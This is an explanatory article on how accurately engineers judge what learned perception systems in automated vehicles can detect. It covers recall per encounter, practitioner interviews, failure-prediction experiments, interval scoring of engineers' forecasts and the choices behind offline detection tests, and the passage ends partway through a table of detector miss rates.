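# How Accurately Engineers Understand What Learned Perception Systems Can Detect

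## What it means to know what a perception system can detect

Self-driving cars, and many other machines that move without a human operator, use learned perception to find the objects around them. Learned perception is software, trained on labelled examples, that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. A label is a person's or program's annotation of what is in a recording. Engineers use labels as the correct answers to train and then test the software. The software finds most of the cars and pedestrians in front of it but misses some. A missed detection is an object that is present and matters to the machine's task but does not appear on the list.

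The engineers who build the rest of the vehicle need to know which objects its perception system is likely to detect. They choose the vehicle's top speed, its braking and the roads it may use on the assumption that the system will detect certain objects in time. Nobody can determine the system's limits by reading its software, so the engineers are relying on beliefs that can be wrong.

### From sensor data to the brakes

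Suppose an adult is walking across a road at night, in rain, 60 metres ahead of an automated car. The car has to go through several stages to brake for that person.

Sensing is the first stage of perception. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) treat it as a channel that carries information from the object to the sensor. Distance, darkness and obstructions such as a parked van all reduce how much information gets through. A person 60 metres away covers few pixels and returns few lidar points, and later stages can use only that data.

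A neural network takes the camera image or lidar points and outputs boxes. Each box has a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score, which ranks how strongly the network's output supports that box. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The same network often does both detection and classification, but the two can fail separately. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes objects that are missed from objects that are detected but misclassified. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes two more errors, which are detecting an object that does not exist and giving a real object the wrong position or size.

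Tracking joins the boxes from successive frames (a frame is one image or one lidar sweep) into a single moving object with a speed and a direction. It also bridges short gaps in detection. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system whose tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, which is 0.9 seconds at ten frames a second. *ADPerf* (2025) describes driving software that treats an obstacle as gone after more than a second without a detection. When the obstacle reappears, the software has no past positions for it and predicts its path poorly.

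The planner uses the list of tracked objects to decide whether to brake, steer or continue, so even a faultless planner will drive at a pedestrian who is not on the list.

The order of the stages varies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs only in simulation. Its radar finds an object and computes the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a camera network decides whether the object is a pedestrian. One check then compares the image with the training data, and another applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. The car brakes only if the detection passes both. These checks are meant to prevent false braking, but either can also reject a real pedestrian.

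### Why engineers have to measure the limits

In hand-written software, a limit such as "ignore anything beyond 80 metres" is a line of code that an engineer can read. Training instead adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the output matches the labels, and no single weight represents "adults in dark coats, up to 45 metres". Czarnecki and Salay therefore count what a model has learned, and what it will do in operation, as a separate source of uncertainty. To find out what the software can detect, engineers have to run it on labelled recordings and count what it detects and misses.

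Measuring recall, the share of the objects present that a system detects, requires a rule for what counts as a hit. *LFA* (2026), a study of camera detectors, uses a common rule that pairs a detected box with a labelled box of the same class if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. Any labelled object without a match is a miss. Recall can be measured per image, counting each appearance of an object in each frame, or per encounter, counting each complete meeting with an object, from when it could first be seen until the car has passed it.

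A false alarm is a detection with no real object behind it. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall, but it usually raises the number of false alarms too. A program that drew boxes everywhere would have perfect recall, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate. False alarms can also be dangerous. SMIRK's engineers rated missing a pedestrian as a more severe hazard than braking suddenly for a false alarm, but they judged that the driver could still brake for a missed pedestrian and would have no chance to counteract the sudden braking.

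A slice is a subset of the test data that shares a condition, such as children at night in rain. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's ODD is very small and covers only rural single-lane asphalt roads, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. Its engineers kept it small so that they could complete a safety argument for all of it. Good test results inside that domain would not support any claim about detecting pedestrians in rain.

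Driving on real roads also produces records of disengagements and incidents. A disengagement is the end of automated driving during a test, either because the system gave up control or because the safety driver supervising the vehicle took over. Antonante and colleagues use the word only for interventions that prevent a hazard, and point out that a fall in their number shows improvement but isn't evidence of safety. An incident report is a record of a crash or other harmful or unlawful event, and may come from a company, a public body or the press. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to be out of its way, the failure may appear in neither kind of record.

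### What a complete belief contains

The claim "the system sees pedestrians at night" is too vague for a test to disprove. A test could disprove the claim "it detects a walking adult at 60 metres at night in rain in 99 of 100 encounters", because it specifies an object, a distance, a set of conditions and a rate. It still needs to specify the time available. Czarnecki and Salay ask for much the same in a perception specification: what to perceive, at what range in which scenario, within what bounds on uncertainty, and how quickly.

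Even the object to be detected needs a careful definition. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, which leaves it unclear whether someone on a skateboard counts. If two labellers classify skateboarders differently, recall figures based on their labels measure different things.

How far away and how quickly a system must detect an object depend on what the vehicle has to do. In *CODEI*, Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) ask whether a city car limited to 30 km/h needs to detect a pedestrian at 1 kilometre, 50 metres or 10 metres, and derive the answer from the information its planner requires. *Accurate, Low-Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing* (2020) calculates a required detection distance of 19.6 metres for a driverless racing car from the whole system's delay and the car's braking rate.

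The same arithmetic applies to the pedestrian in the rain. If the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A detection at 60 metres leaves 36 metres, or 2.6 seconds, for tracking, planning and any early misses. From 80 km/h the car needs about 62 metres to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian even if the belief about detection were true. The full belief is therefore that the system detects a walking adult at 60 metres, at night in rain, in 99 of 100 encounters, at least 2.5 seconds before a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake.

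### Recall per image and recall per encounter

Mistakes about the required rate are the easiest to overlook, because most tests count images, while a pedestrian's safety depends on the whole encounter. Suppose a detector has 90% recall per image, so it misses one appearance in ten, and ten misses in a row are enough to cause a crash. If each miss is independent of the last, the chance of ten in a row is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. If instead every miss has a cause that lasts the whole encounter, such as a dark coat against a dark road, the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten images or in none, and the chance is 1 in 10, even though recall per image is still 90%.

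Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small shared cause can make a run of misses much more likely than it would be if misses were independent. Suppose the detector never finds 2% of pedestrians and finds the others in about 92% of images. Recall per image is still 90%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in ten straight images is about 1 in 50, almost entirely because of the 2% it never finds.

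Salay and colleagues did this kind of calculation for a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. From physics and simulation, they found that the shortest interruption of braking that leads to a crash is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker drops the vehicle only after nine misses, so a crash requires at least fourteen misses in an approach of at most 55 frames. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames, and they raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of fourteen or more is about 1 in 87,000. But they also say that independence is a suitable assumption only for typical cars, and that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If the whole 6.7% came from such cars, about one approach in fifteen would meet the condition for a crash.

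Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, counted the frames between an object's appearance and its first detection, for 666 objects in general video of animals and vehicles. If misses in different frames were independent, the detector Faster R-CNN should have left 0.4% of objects undetected for more than 100 frames, but it left 3.6%. Another detector, R-FCN, should have left 5.3% and left 10.2%. The worst cases they show were very low in resolution, cut off by the edge of the picture or largely hidden. These are old detectors on footage that mostly has nothing to do with driving, so the ratios will not apply to a current car. But a current car's misses are probably not independent either, since a pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next.

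Several networks can also fail at once for the same reason, such as an obstruction in front of all of them, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. In a road test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a car travelling at 25 mph, with a stopping distance of 19 metres, approached a stop sign partly hidden by a person. The models at first agreed that there was no sign, and they detected it too late to be safe.

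Standard scores hide much of this. Mao and colleagues note that average precision, the usual summary of a detector's quality, is the same whether a detector finds an object only in the second half of its appearances or in every other frame. A tracker can fill in the alternating gaps, but it can't follow an object that hasn't been detected yet. *Following the Flow* (2026), on small objects seen by event cameras (which register changes in brightness), therefore also reports the longest run of consecutive misses as a share of the time the object was present.

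SMIRK's engineers set a limit on repeated misses as well as on the overall miss rate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. It also requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once. A detector could meet the first requirement and fail the second. It would pass about 96% of sequences if it missed 7% of the time, independently in each image, and 93% if it always missed the same 7% of pedestrians and always detected the rest. However, at ten images a second, five images cover only half a second, which is much shorter than an encounter with a pedestrian.

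### Four ways for the belief to be wrong

Engineers may simply be wrong about the detection rate. For example, they may believe the car detects a walking adult in 99 of 100 encounters when the true figure is 93, so it misses seven times as many people as they planned for. This can happen when they mistake recall per image for recall per encounter, which can make their estimate too high or too low. Counting detections over enough labelled encounters will correct the estimate, though this can require a very large number of encounters.

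A correct rate can also mislead if it covers too broad a range of conditions. Suppose 95% of the night-time test encounters took place under street lamps, where the system detected 99.5% of pedestrians, and 5% on unlit roads, where it detected 90%. The overall rate is 99%, but on unlit roads the system misses one pedestrian in ten. Engineers call a circumstance that brings out a weakness of the system, such as the lack of street lamps, a triggering condition. Splitting the data by condition exposes the problem if each slice is big enough. In the calculation by Salay and colleagues, crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the data and contributed almost nine-tenths of the estimated risk, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them, 4.5% against 5.2%. The high estimate came entirely from the margin for error, which was large because only 67 of the frames with a car ahead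 were crowded, too few to show whether crowds were dangerous.

Engineers' beliefs about what a system can detect may omit some objects entirely. "Walking adult" leaves out a person who has fallen, a person sitting on the kerb with his legs in the road, and a person pushing a bicycle, like the woman an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, and the simulator's catalogue offered men, women and boys but no girls. SMIRK's engineers wrote these gaps down, so a reviewer can object to them. If nobody has thought of an object, the test set has no labels or slice for it, and recall can be excellent even if the system misses that object. Czarnecki and Salay conclude that finding such cases takes extensive testing and data collection in the field, because nobody can construct them from what is already known.

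Finally, engineers may accept a weak detector because they trust the system to recognize when its perception is impaired, and to slow down or hand over control. Relying on this function, called degradation detection, adds a second claim about detection, with its own rate and conditions. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) explains why missed objects make that claim hard to satisfy. The planner receives no sign that anything is absent, and a missed pedestrian may leave no box at all, so there is no low confidence score to act on. In the paper's test on a lidar detector, a warning based on the highest confidence score in each frame did worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and so have higher top scores. The paper's own monitor, which reads the network's internal activity over several frames, did better. But when set to catch 95% of the frames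 with a miss, it also raised the alarm in 76% of the frames without one, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would rarely drive at normal speed.

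## Recording what engineers expect the system to detect, and scoring it

To find out whether an engineer is wrong about a perception system, somebody has to record what the engineer expects before the test, because afterwards a measured recall of 93% easily looks like roughly what everyone expected. Interviews with engineers show how they form such expectations and why they find it hard to put numbers on them. Researchers have also run experiments in which people guess where a model fails, but the participants were mostly students, paid online workers and people with mixed experience of machine learning. A limited search found no study in which perception engineers forecast detection rates and researchers scored the forecasts. A company could run such a study with test data it collects anyway.

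### What engineers say about specifying perception

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies that work on automated driving and driver assistance. They published the first results in 2023 and a longer journal version in 2024. Between December 2021 and April 2022, they held seven group interviews of one and a half to two hours with product owners, test engineers, machine-learning engineers, system architects and others. They showed each group a diagram that ran from data quality, through label precision and model accuracy, to the quality of the driving function, and asked how requirements at one end relate to requirements at the other. The participants come from a fairly small circle, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and open calls to the Swedish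 car industry, and some of the researchers work for companies in the field.

Engineers normally start from a safety goal for the whole vehicle and divide it into requirements for smaller parts, until each part has a figure they can test. Seventeen of the 19 participants discussed this process, and they described it as workable down to the learned components but very difficult beyond that. One said that "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". Another could work out from a driving function roughly how accurate the system had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software works. Developers have to work out the label precision, and the participant warned that things easily get lost in the process.

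Some teams therefore work out the specification through testing. One participant described starting with a rough, obvious set of requirements and learning from real-world tests "exactly how we want to behave". Another said that requirements at any level should reflect the engineers' current best interpretation and will change as they learn. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but it makes the requirements document a poor record of what the engineers originally expected. If they revise a requirement each time they see a result, the final version will agree with the tests even if their original expectations were badly wrong. To preserve those expectations, they would have to keep the earlier version and the date they changed it.

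The participants could not disclose their numerical targets because of confidentiality, but they described the difficulty of setting them. One wondered whether recognizing 99% of bounding boxes was enough, and how to trade recall against precision, the share of detections that correspond to real objects. Even an agreed figure for boxes would be a target per image and would not specify recall per encounter. Other participants described clients who set precise accuracy requirements and then send data on which nobody could meet them. Such clients have a definite belief about what a detector can do, and find out that it is wrong only when someone looks at the recordings.

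Eleven participants talked about scenarios and edge cases, meaning situations that are rare in the data but matter for safety. One said that cars "will end up in situations that no one could predict", and that human drivers handle these well and neural networks will not. Participants also raised problems with predictable situations. One asked how to define the bounding box for a child pedestrian and how to make sure that the data cover a wide enough variety of children. Another pointed out that recordings of animals are hard to come by, so engineers need a way to search their data for the few frames that contain one. An engineer asked about recall for animals may therefore have very little evidence on which to base an answer.

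The operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a car is designed for, came up in all seven interviews. Several participants mentioned ODD exit detection, in which the car detects that it has left those conditions. To specify this, engineers have to say what the system must detect and how accurately, and those requirements differ between a motorway and a city street. So an engineer who relies on the car to hand over control in heavy rain needs two forecasts, one of how well it will detect pedestrians in permitted weather and one of how well it will detect that the weather is no longer permitted.

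Participants saw data quality as a limit on every other figure. One, who works on image quality, can set measurable requirements for properties such as sharpness, but said the effect of these properties on a learned model's performance is "not at all linear". The same participant doubted whether figures from simulation would match reality. Another suspected that annotators label people less accurately on rainy nights than by day, which would make measured recall unreliable in those conditions. Participants noted that performance on the road is unlikely to exceed performance in the laboratory, which gives engineers an upper limit for a forecast but no lower one.

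Two remarks contain beliefs that a company could test. One participant explained that engineers run several algorithms on several sensors in parallel, so it is "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". Engineers could check this by counting the encounters in which every algorithm missed the pedestrian. In the other remark, a participant said they had asked makers of positioning systems and maps for a study supporting their reliability claims but had never received one, and called choosing a supplier a leap of faith. When a carmaker buys its perception system from another company in the same way, its engineers may hold beliefs about detection that they have never been able to check.

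### Interviews published in 2026

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners who test whole driving systems at nine companies in six countries, including China, Germany, Japan and the UK. The practitioners singled out perception as especially hard to test because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce in simulation. They described several ways to add scenarios to a test collection, but none reported an established method for telling when the collection covers enough.

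Some of these companies base release decisions partly on what engineers expect of the system. Two participants described a rule under which a system moves to the next stage once the team has collected enough driving data and the system has kept behaving as expected over that mileage. Vague expectations make this rule easy to meet, since almost any mileage without a serious incident is consistent with "it performs well at night". Two participants also said they rely partly on engineering experience when it is unclear whether testing is sufficient, and two said that time and resources influence how much testing gets done. One engineer added that a model can behave differently once it is converted to run on the vehicle's smaller computer, so what engineers believed about the development version may not hold for the version in the car. The study had nine interviewees, seven of them recruited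 through existing contacts, so it can't show how common these practices are.

The clearest case of a useful expectation comes from Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. They interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker about data leakage, which occurs when the test set contains images identical or very similar to those in the training set. A model can then score well by recognizing scenes it has already seen. One engineer had pooled the images from all the company's vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Because a vehicle records many nearly identical frames of the same street, such a split puts images of the same scene in both sets.

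One machine-learning engineer described the effect of a leak as "unexpectedly high performance for scenarios where we don't have much data". The team had expected poor results there. Another said that a result that is too good to be true should be doubted and rechecked. In these cases the engineers' belief was correct despite the inflated measurement. But when nobody has written down a forecast, smaller errors are easy to miss. Engineers will notice a recall of 98% where they expected something poor, but they probably won't notice a leak that lifts recall from 88% to 93% if they had only a vague sense that the detector was fairly good.

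Knowledge in this company also varied by job role. All six people who worked on data and models had encountered leakage, while the design and verification engineers had never come across an example in their work. One design engineer did not consider leakage at all, since designing the system architecture doesn't require it. The people who set the vehicle's requirements may therefore trust a recall figure that the people who produced it would question, so a company that collects forecasts should collect them from each role separately.

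Engineers' correct beliefs about what a system can detect may become outdated when the system changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They describe "semantic drift", in which retraining changes what a system does while the written requirements stay the same. A new camera or lidar also changes the range, resolution or field of view that the requirements assumed, and if nobody updates the test documents, engineers keep using the old figures. One interviewee said that "even the same hardware can behave differently because of new software". The quoted remarks are stronger evidence that systems change often than that documents fall behind, since much of the claim about documents rests on Saeeda and Abraham's interpretation. Still, a forecast should name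 the software version and sensors it refers to, and engineers should make a new one after retraining.

Engineers in each of these four studies answered questions about their work, but none was asked to predict a recall that could be compared with a test result. The studies show where an engineer's understanding of the system could be wrong, but not how often it is.

### Experiments on predicting where a vision model fails

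In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the engineers' task. They trained a network to say which objects appear in everyday photographs, then looked for groups of images in which it overlooked an object unusually often. To find these groups, they used two slice discovery algorithms, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, which clustered similar images that the network tended to get wrong. For comparison, they also formed groups by picking at random from the network's errors.

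Fifteen computer science students, all with some training or work experience in machine learning or computer vision, each looked at the top 20 images from each of 12 groups, with the network's errors marked. For each group, they described the kind of image on which the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. That gave 180 hypotheses. To test each one, the researchers searched for up to 40 other photographs that matched the description and calculated the gap between the network's accuracy on all images of that object and its accuracy on the matching ones. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They left out 44 hypotheses for which they could not find 15 matching images.

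Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. Students who had looked at random errors were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% with PLANESPOT and 73% with DOMINO. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant. These percentages are a little uncertain, because an accuracy near 50% measured on a group of images has a standard error of about 13 points for 15 images and about 8 points for 40. Some hypotheses may therefore have been wrongly accepted or rejected.

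Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 images. These were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two programs. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs are built to return errors. A program may pick out the snowy photographs in which the network failed and leave out those in which it succeeded, and someone who sees only the selection will conclude that snow is the problem. The students also disagreed about what the images had in common. Three students saw each group, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the groups that the programs had found. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions.

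Engineers often learn about their system in a similar way, by reviewing clips that someone saved because the car failed. Ten clips of missed pedestrians in the rain don't show that recall is lower in rain, because nobody saved the clips of pedestrians the car detected in the rain. To find out, the engineers would have to take a new sample of encounters with pedestrians in the rain, regardless of whether the car detected them. Johnson and colleagues did essentially this for each hypothesis.

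People can also look for failures without first being shown an example. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a hate speech classifier or an adult content classifier would mislabel. Workers earned up to 50 cents per page, with higher payments for errors the classifier made with more confidence. The researchers compared this method with the usual check, in which people inspect a random sample of pages spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores.

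| Classifier | Errors among pages that workers submitted | Errors in the usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | just over 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas the usual check found mostly borderline cases. The errors also formed coherent groups, so the workers had found whole areas that the classifiers missed. But the 27% does not measure how well people predict errors, because the workers could see the classifier's answer before they decided whether to submit a page. The study shows that people who are paid to search and given immediate feedback find failures that a standard sample would miss.

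Its early versions show why rewards for engineers' forecasts need careful design. When Attenberg and colleagues paid the same for every kind of error, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find than the hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random web addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

Later work relies more on software to search for errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divides the data into regions and uses an algorithm to find those where confident errors are concentrated. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* involves people again, by showing workers simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its high-confidence predictions. Gao and colleagues also combined people and software in AdaVision, a tool for finding bugs in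 vision models. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), they report that users found more bugs when the tool adapted to their earlier finds, and that training on those bugs improved the models. According to *What could go wrong?* (2024), the field has since been moving from methods that involve people towards automatic detection of failures. If so, newer papers will contain less evidence about what people can predict unaided.

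Engineers might hope to see a weakness in advance by examining how the network reaches its answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this is possible with explanation methods, which show, for example, which parts of an image or which training images influenced the answer. The researchers trained models to rely on an irrelevant signal (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They called a model spurious if adding the signal to an image that lacked it switched the answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

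In the user study, 200 participants judged a model that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and did not warn the other. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the defect. In the warned group, only concept activation helped, and only when the signal was visible. This method measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names, so the user has to suspect the concept first.

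A pedestrian detector could have a similar weakness if it relied on crossings to find pedestrians, because most of the people in its training data were using one. Engineers who suspected this could test it by measuring recall away from crossings. The experiment suggests that engineers who didn't suspect it would be unlikely to notice it from explanations alone. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a later paper, argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown signals of this kind, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation method. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, somebody has to draw the right conclusion from it, and the participants in the earlier study failed to do that.

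Without any tools, an engineer may judge whether an image is difficult just by looking at it. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust that judgement. It compares the mistakes people and models make when classifying distorted images. One person's mistakes predicted another person's answers better than they predicted any model's. Human accuracy also varied less across types of distortion, while models did well on some types and badly on others. An engineer who can easily see a pedestrian through a rain-streaked lens has therefore learned little about whether the detector will find the pedestrian. A second engineer's agreement adds even less, because the two see in much the same way.

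### How far these results apply to perception engineers

The percentages from these experiments can't be used as the error rate of an engineer's forecasts. Johnson and colleagues' students had about 40 minutes with a model they had never seen, while an engineer may know the training data, the sensors and the results of every earlier version. Engineers should do considerably better on familiar slices. The students also had an easier question, since they only had to say that accuracy was much lower in some group, while an engineer choosing a vehicle's top speed needs to know whether recall at 60 metres is 99% or 93%. Finally, the students worked from the model's actual errors, which an engineer forecasting before a test doesn't have.

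The sources of error are more likely to carry over to engineers than the rates. Engineers also see only a selection of failures, judge images by human vision, and have trouble noticing that a detector depends on something unless someone has suggested it. Experience does not obviously remove any of these problems, and it may add another, because an engineer who remembers last year's detector well can be confidently wrong about this year's. A company can test whether experience helps its own engineers more than it hurts.

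### A procedure for scoring forecasts

No company can test every combination of object, distance and weather, so it relies on its engineers' judgement for the untested ones. The best available evidence of how good that judgement is comes from scoring their forecasts for the tested combinations, even though those forecasts are no longer needed once recall has been measured. The scores may overstate how well engineers can predict the untested combinations, because companies tend to test the conditions they understand.

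The first step is for someone other than the forecasters to choose the slices, say 20, before anyone sees a result. If the engineers chose their own, they could pick the ones they were sure of. The set should include some slices that look difficult or that earlier tests left out. Each slice needs an object, a distance and a set of conditions, along with the software version, the confidence threshold and the rule for what counts as a hit. Recall should be calculated per encounter. The test recordings must come from different places and drives than the training data, or leakage will raise the measured recall.

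Each engineer then writes down a best guess and a 90% range for every slice, without seeing anyone else's. A 90% range is one that the engineer thinks recall has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding. The engineers work alone so that the company can see where they disagree. If one expects 95% and another 75%, the company knows before running the test that at least one of them is wrong. Each engineer should also give a short reason for each range and name one unlisted group on which they expect the system to do badly, so that the test team can collect data on it.

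After the test, someone counts how many ranges contain the measured value. Over 20 slices, 90% ranges should contain it about 18 times. In an invented example, one engineer's ranges contain it 11 times. The table shows four of the 20 slices from this example, all at 60 metres.

| Slice | Engineer's 90% range | Encounters detected | Measured recall | Range holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking adult, street lamps, dry night | 96–99% | 1,176 of 1,200 | 98% | Yes |
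| Walking adult, street lamps, rainy night | 90–97% | 850 of 1,000 | 85% | No |
| Person pushing a bicycle, unlit road, dry night | 88–96% | 34 of 40 | 85% | No |
| Person sitting on the kerb, daytime | 60–95% | 82 of 100 | 82% | Yes |

If each range had a 90% chance of containing the measured value, and the slices were independent, a result of 11 or fewer would occur about once in 17,000 tests. The engineer's ranges were therefore almost certainly too narrow or in the wrong place. A result of 16 or fewer would occur about 13% of the time, so 16 would be no reason to doubt an engineer's judgement. The direction of the errors also matters. If recall is below the range, the vehicle may be driving faster than its perception allows. If recall is above the range, the company has usually lost only some performance, although it should check for leakage before trusting the result.

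Counting only how often the measured value falls within the stated range would reward an engineer who gave a range of 0% to 100% every time. Statisticians avoid this with the interval score, which is the width of the range in percentage points plus a penalty if the measured value lies outside it. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the measured value and the nearer end of the range. Lower scores are better, and engineers get the lowest score on average by stating the range they actually believe. The vague forecast for the person on the kerb scores 35. The forecast for adults in the rain scores 7 for its width plus 20 times 5 for its error, or 107. A range of 0% to 100%, which gives no information, would have scored better on this slice, at 100.

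### How sampling error complicates the verdict

The two failed forecasts in the table both have a measured recall of 85%, but the evidence against the rain forecast is much stronger. The system made 850 detections in 1,000 rainy encounters, so the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 83% to 87%. That is entirely below the engineer's range, so the engineer was wrong. For a person pushing a bicycle, the system made 34 detections in 40 encounters, which gives a wider interval of about 71% to 93%. This overlaps a good part of the engineer's range of 88% to 96%, so the engineer may well have been right.

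Suppose that true recall for people pushing bicycles is 90%, well inside the engineer's range. The measured value would fall inside the range only if the system detected 36, 37 or 38 of the 40 people, and the chance of that is about 55%. In the other 45% or so of tests, a correct belief would be scored as an error. If all 20 slices were like this one, the expected number of successes would be 11, the same as the engineer's actual result, even though every range contained the true recall. With 1,000 encounters per slice, the same belief would be scored as an error less than 2% of the time.

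The engineer's range describes the system's true recall, but the test only estimates it, so somebody should widen the range to allow for the number of encounters before scoring it. For the bicycle slice, a range of 88% to 96% for true recall becomes roughly 84% to 100% for the value measured in 40 encounters, and the measured 85% now falls inside. For a slice with 1,000 encounters, the range hardly changes. The engineers don't have to do this calculation themselves, and they shouldn't include sampling error in their own ranges if someone else will add it later.

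Suppose this correction removes three of the engineer's nine errors, all from small slices, and leaves the six from large slices. The score is now 14 out of 20, which would happen by chance about once in 90 tests. The engineer still looks overconfident, but the evidence is much weaker than before. Slices that are too small can also hide errors, because nearly any forecast will pass after the ranges are widened. The test team should therefore calculate the widened ranges in advance and drop or enlarge any slice too small to show that an engineer is wrong.

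The correction assumes that encounters within a slice are independent, which they may not be. If the 40 encounters involved the same five people with the same five bicycles, they contain less information than 40 independent ones, and the range should be even wider. Label errors add uncertainty that more encounters will not remove.

Errors on different slices can also share a cause. If all six remaining errors are in rain, they may come from one mistaken belief about how the camera performs in rain. The once-in-90 calculation then no longer applies, because it is valid only when the errors are independent. The engineer may be a good judge of everything except rain. Adding more engineers doesn't solve this. Five engineers and 20 slices produce 100 ranges, but those ranges are scored against only 20 measurements, and if the engineers all learned about the camera from the same test report, they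 will probably be wrong about the same slices.

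## Measuring detection on labelled data

A company can score its engineers' forecasts only if it has a measured recall to compare them with. That figure usually comes from an offline test, in which the detector processes recordings and a program compares its boxes with the labels. Offline tests are quick enough to repeat after every retraining. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing a lidar detector's scores from saved logs took about four minutes, whereas driving the same detector along 36 simulated routes took three days. But the result of an offline test depends on choices the test team made, and engineers who don't know those choices can easily misread it.

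### From recordings to recall

The test team first chooses recordings, which determine the conditions the test can cover. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from public datasets. Too few images showed fog or snow to analyse those conditions. Only 277 clearly showed rain, compared with 3,800 that clearly did not.

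Labellers then draw a box around each pedestrian, but tests often leave out people who look small or are partly hidden. Li and colleagues counted only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. Suppose a camera shows a 1.75-metre adult as 50 pixels tall at a distance of 35 metres. At 60 metres the same adult is 29 pixels tall, so a test with this rule would not measure detection of walking adults at that distance. A child 1.2 metres tall would be excluded beyond 24 metres.

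Next, a program matches the detector's boxes to the labels, usually by requiring an overlap of at least 50%. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with the highest-confidence box and pairs it with the labelled pedestrian it overlaps most. Any second box on the same pedestrian counts as a false alarm.

For example, a label might be 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall. If the detected box is the same size but shifted 10 pixels sideways, the two share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together, so the overlap is 60% and the pedestrian counts as detected. If the shift is 15 pixels, the overlap falls to 45%, and the box counts as both a miss and a false alarm. For the camera described above, 15 pixels is about 26 centimetres at that pedestrian's distance, and a car would probably brake for the misplaced box anyway.

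The rule is even harder to satisfy for small objects seen from above, as in lidar data. A pedestrian's footprint may be only 60 centimetres across, so a box 60 centimetres out of place doesn't overlap it at all. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, therefore counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the label's centre. Two teams can report different recall for the same detector on the same recordings because they use different matching rules.

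The team also has to choose a confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities, and calculated the share that each detector missed at four thresholds. The results for four of the detectors were:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
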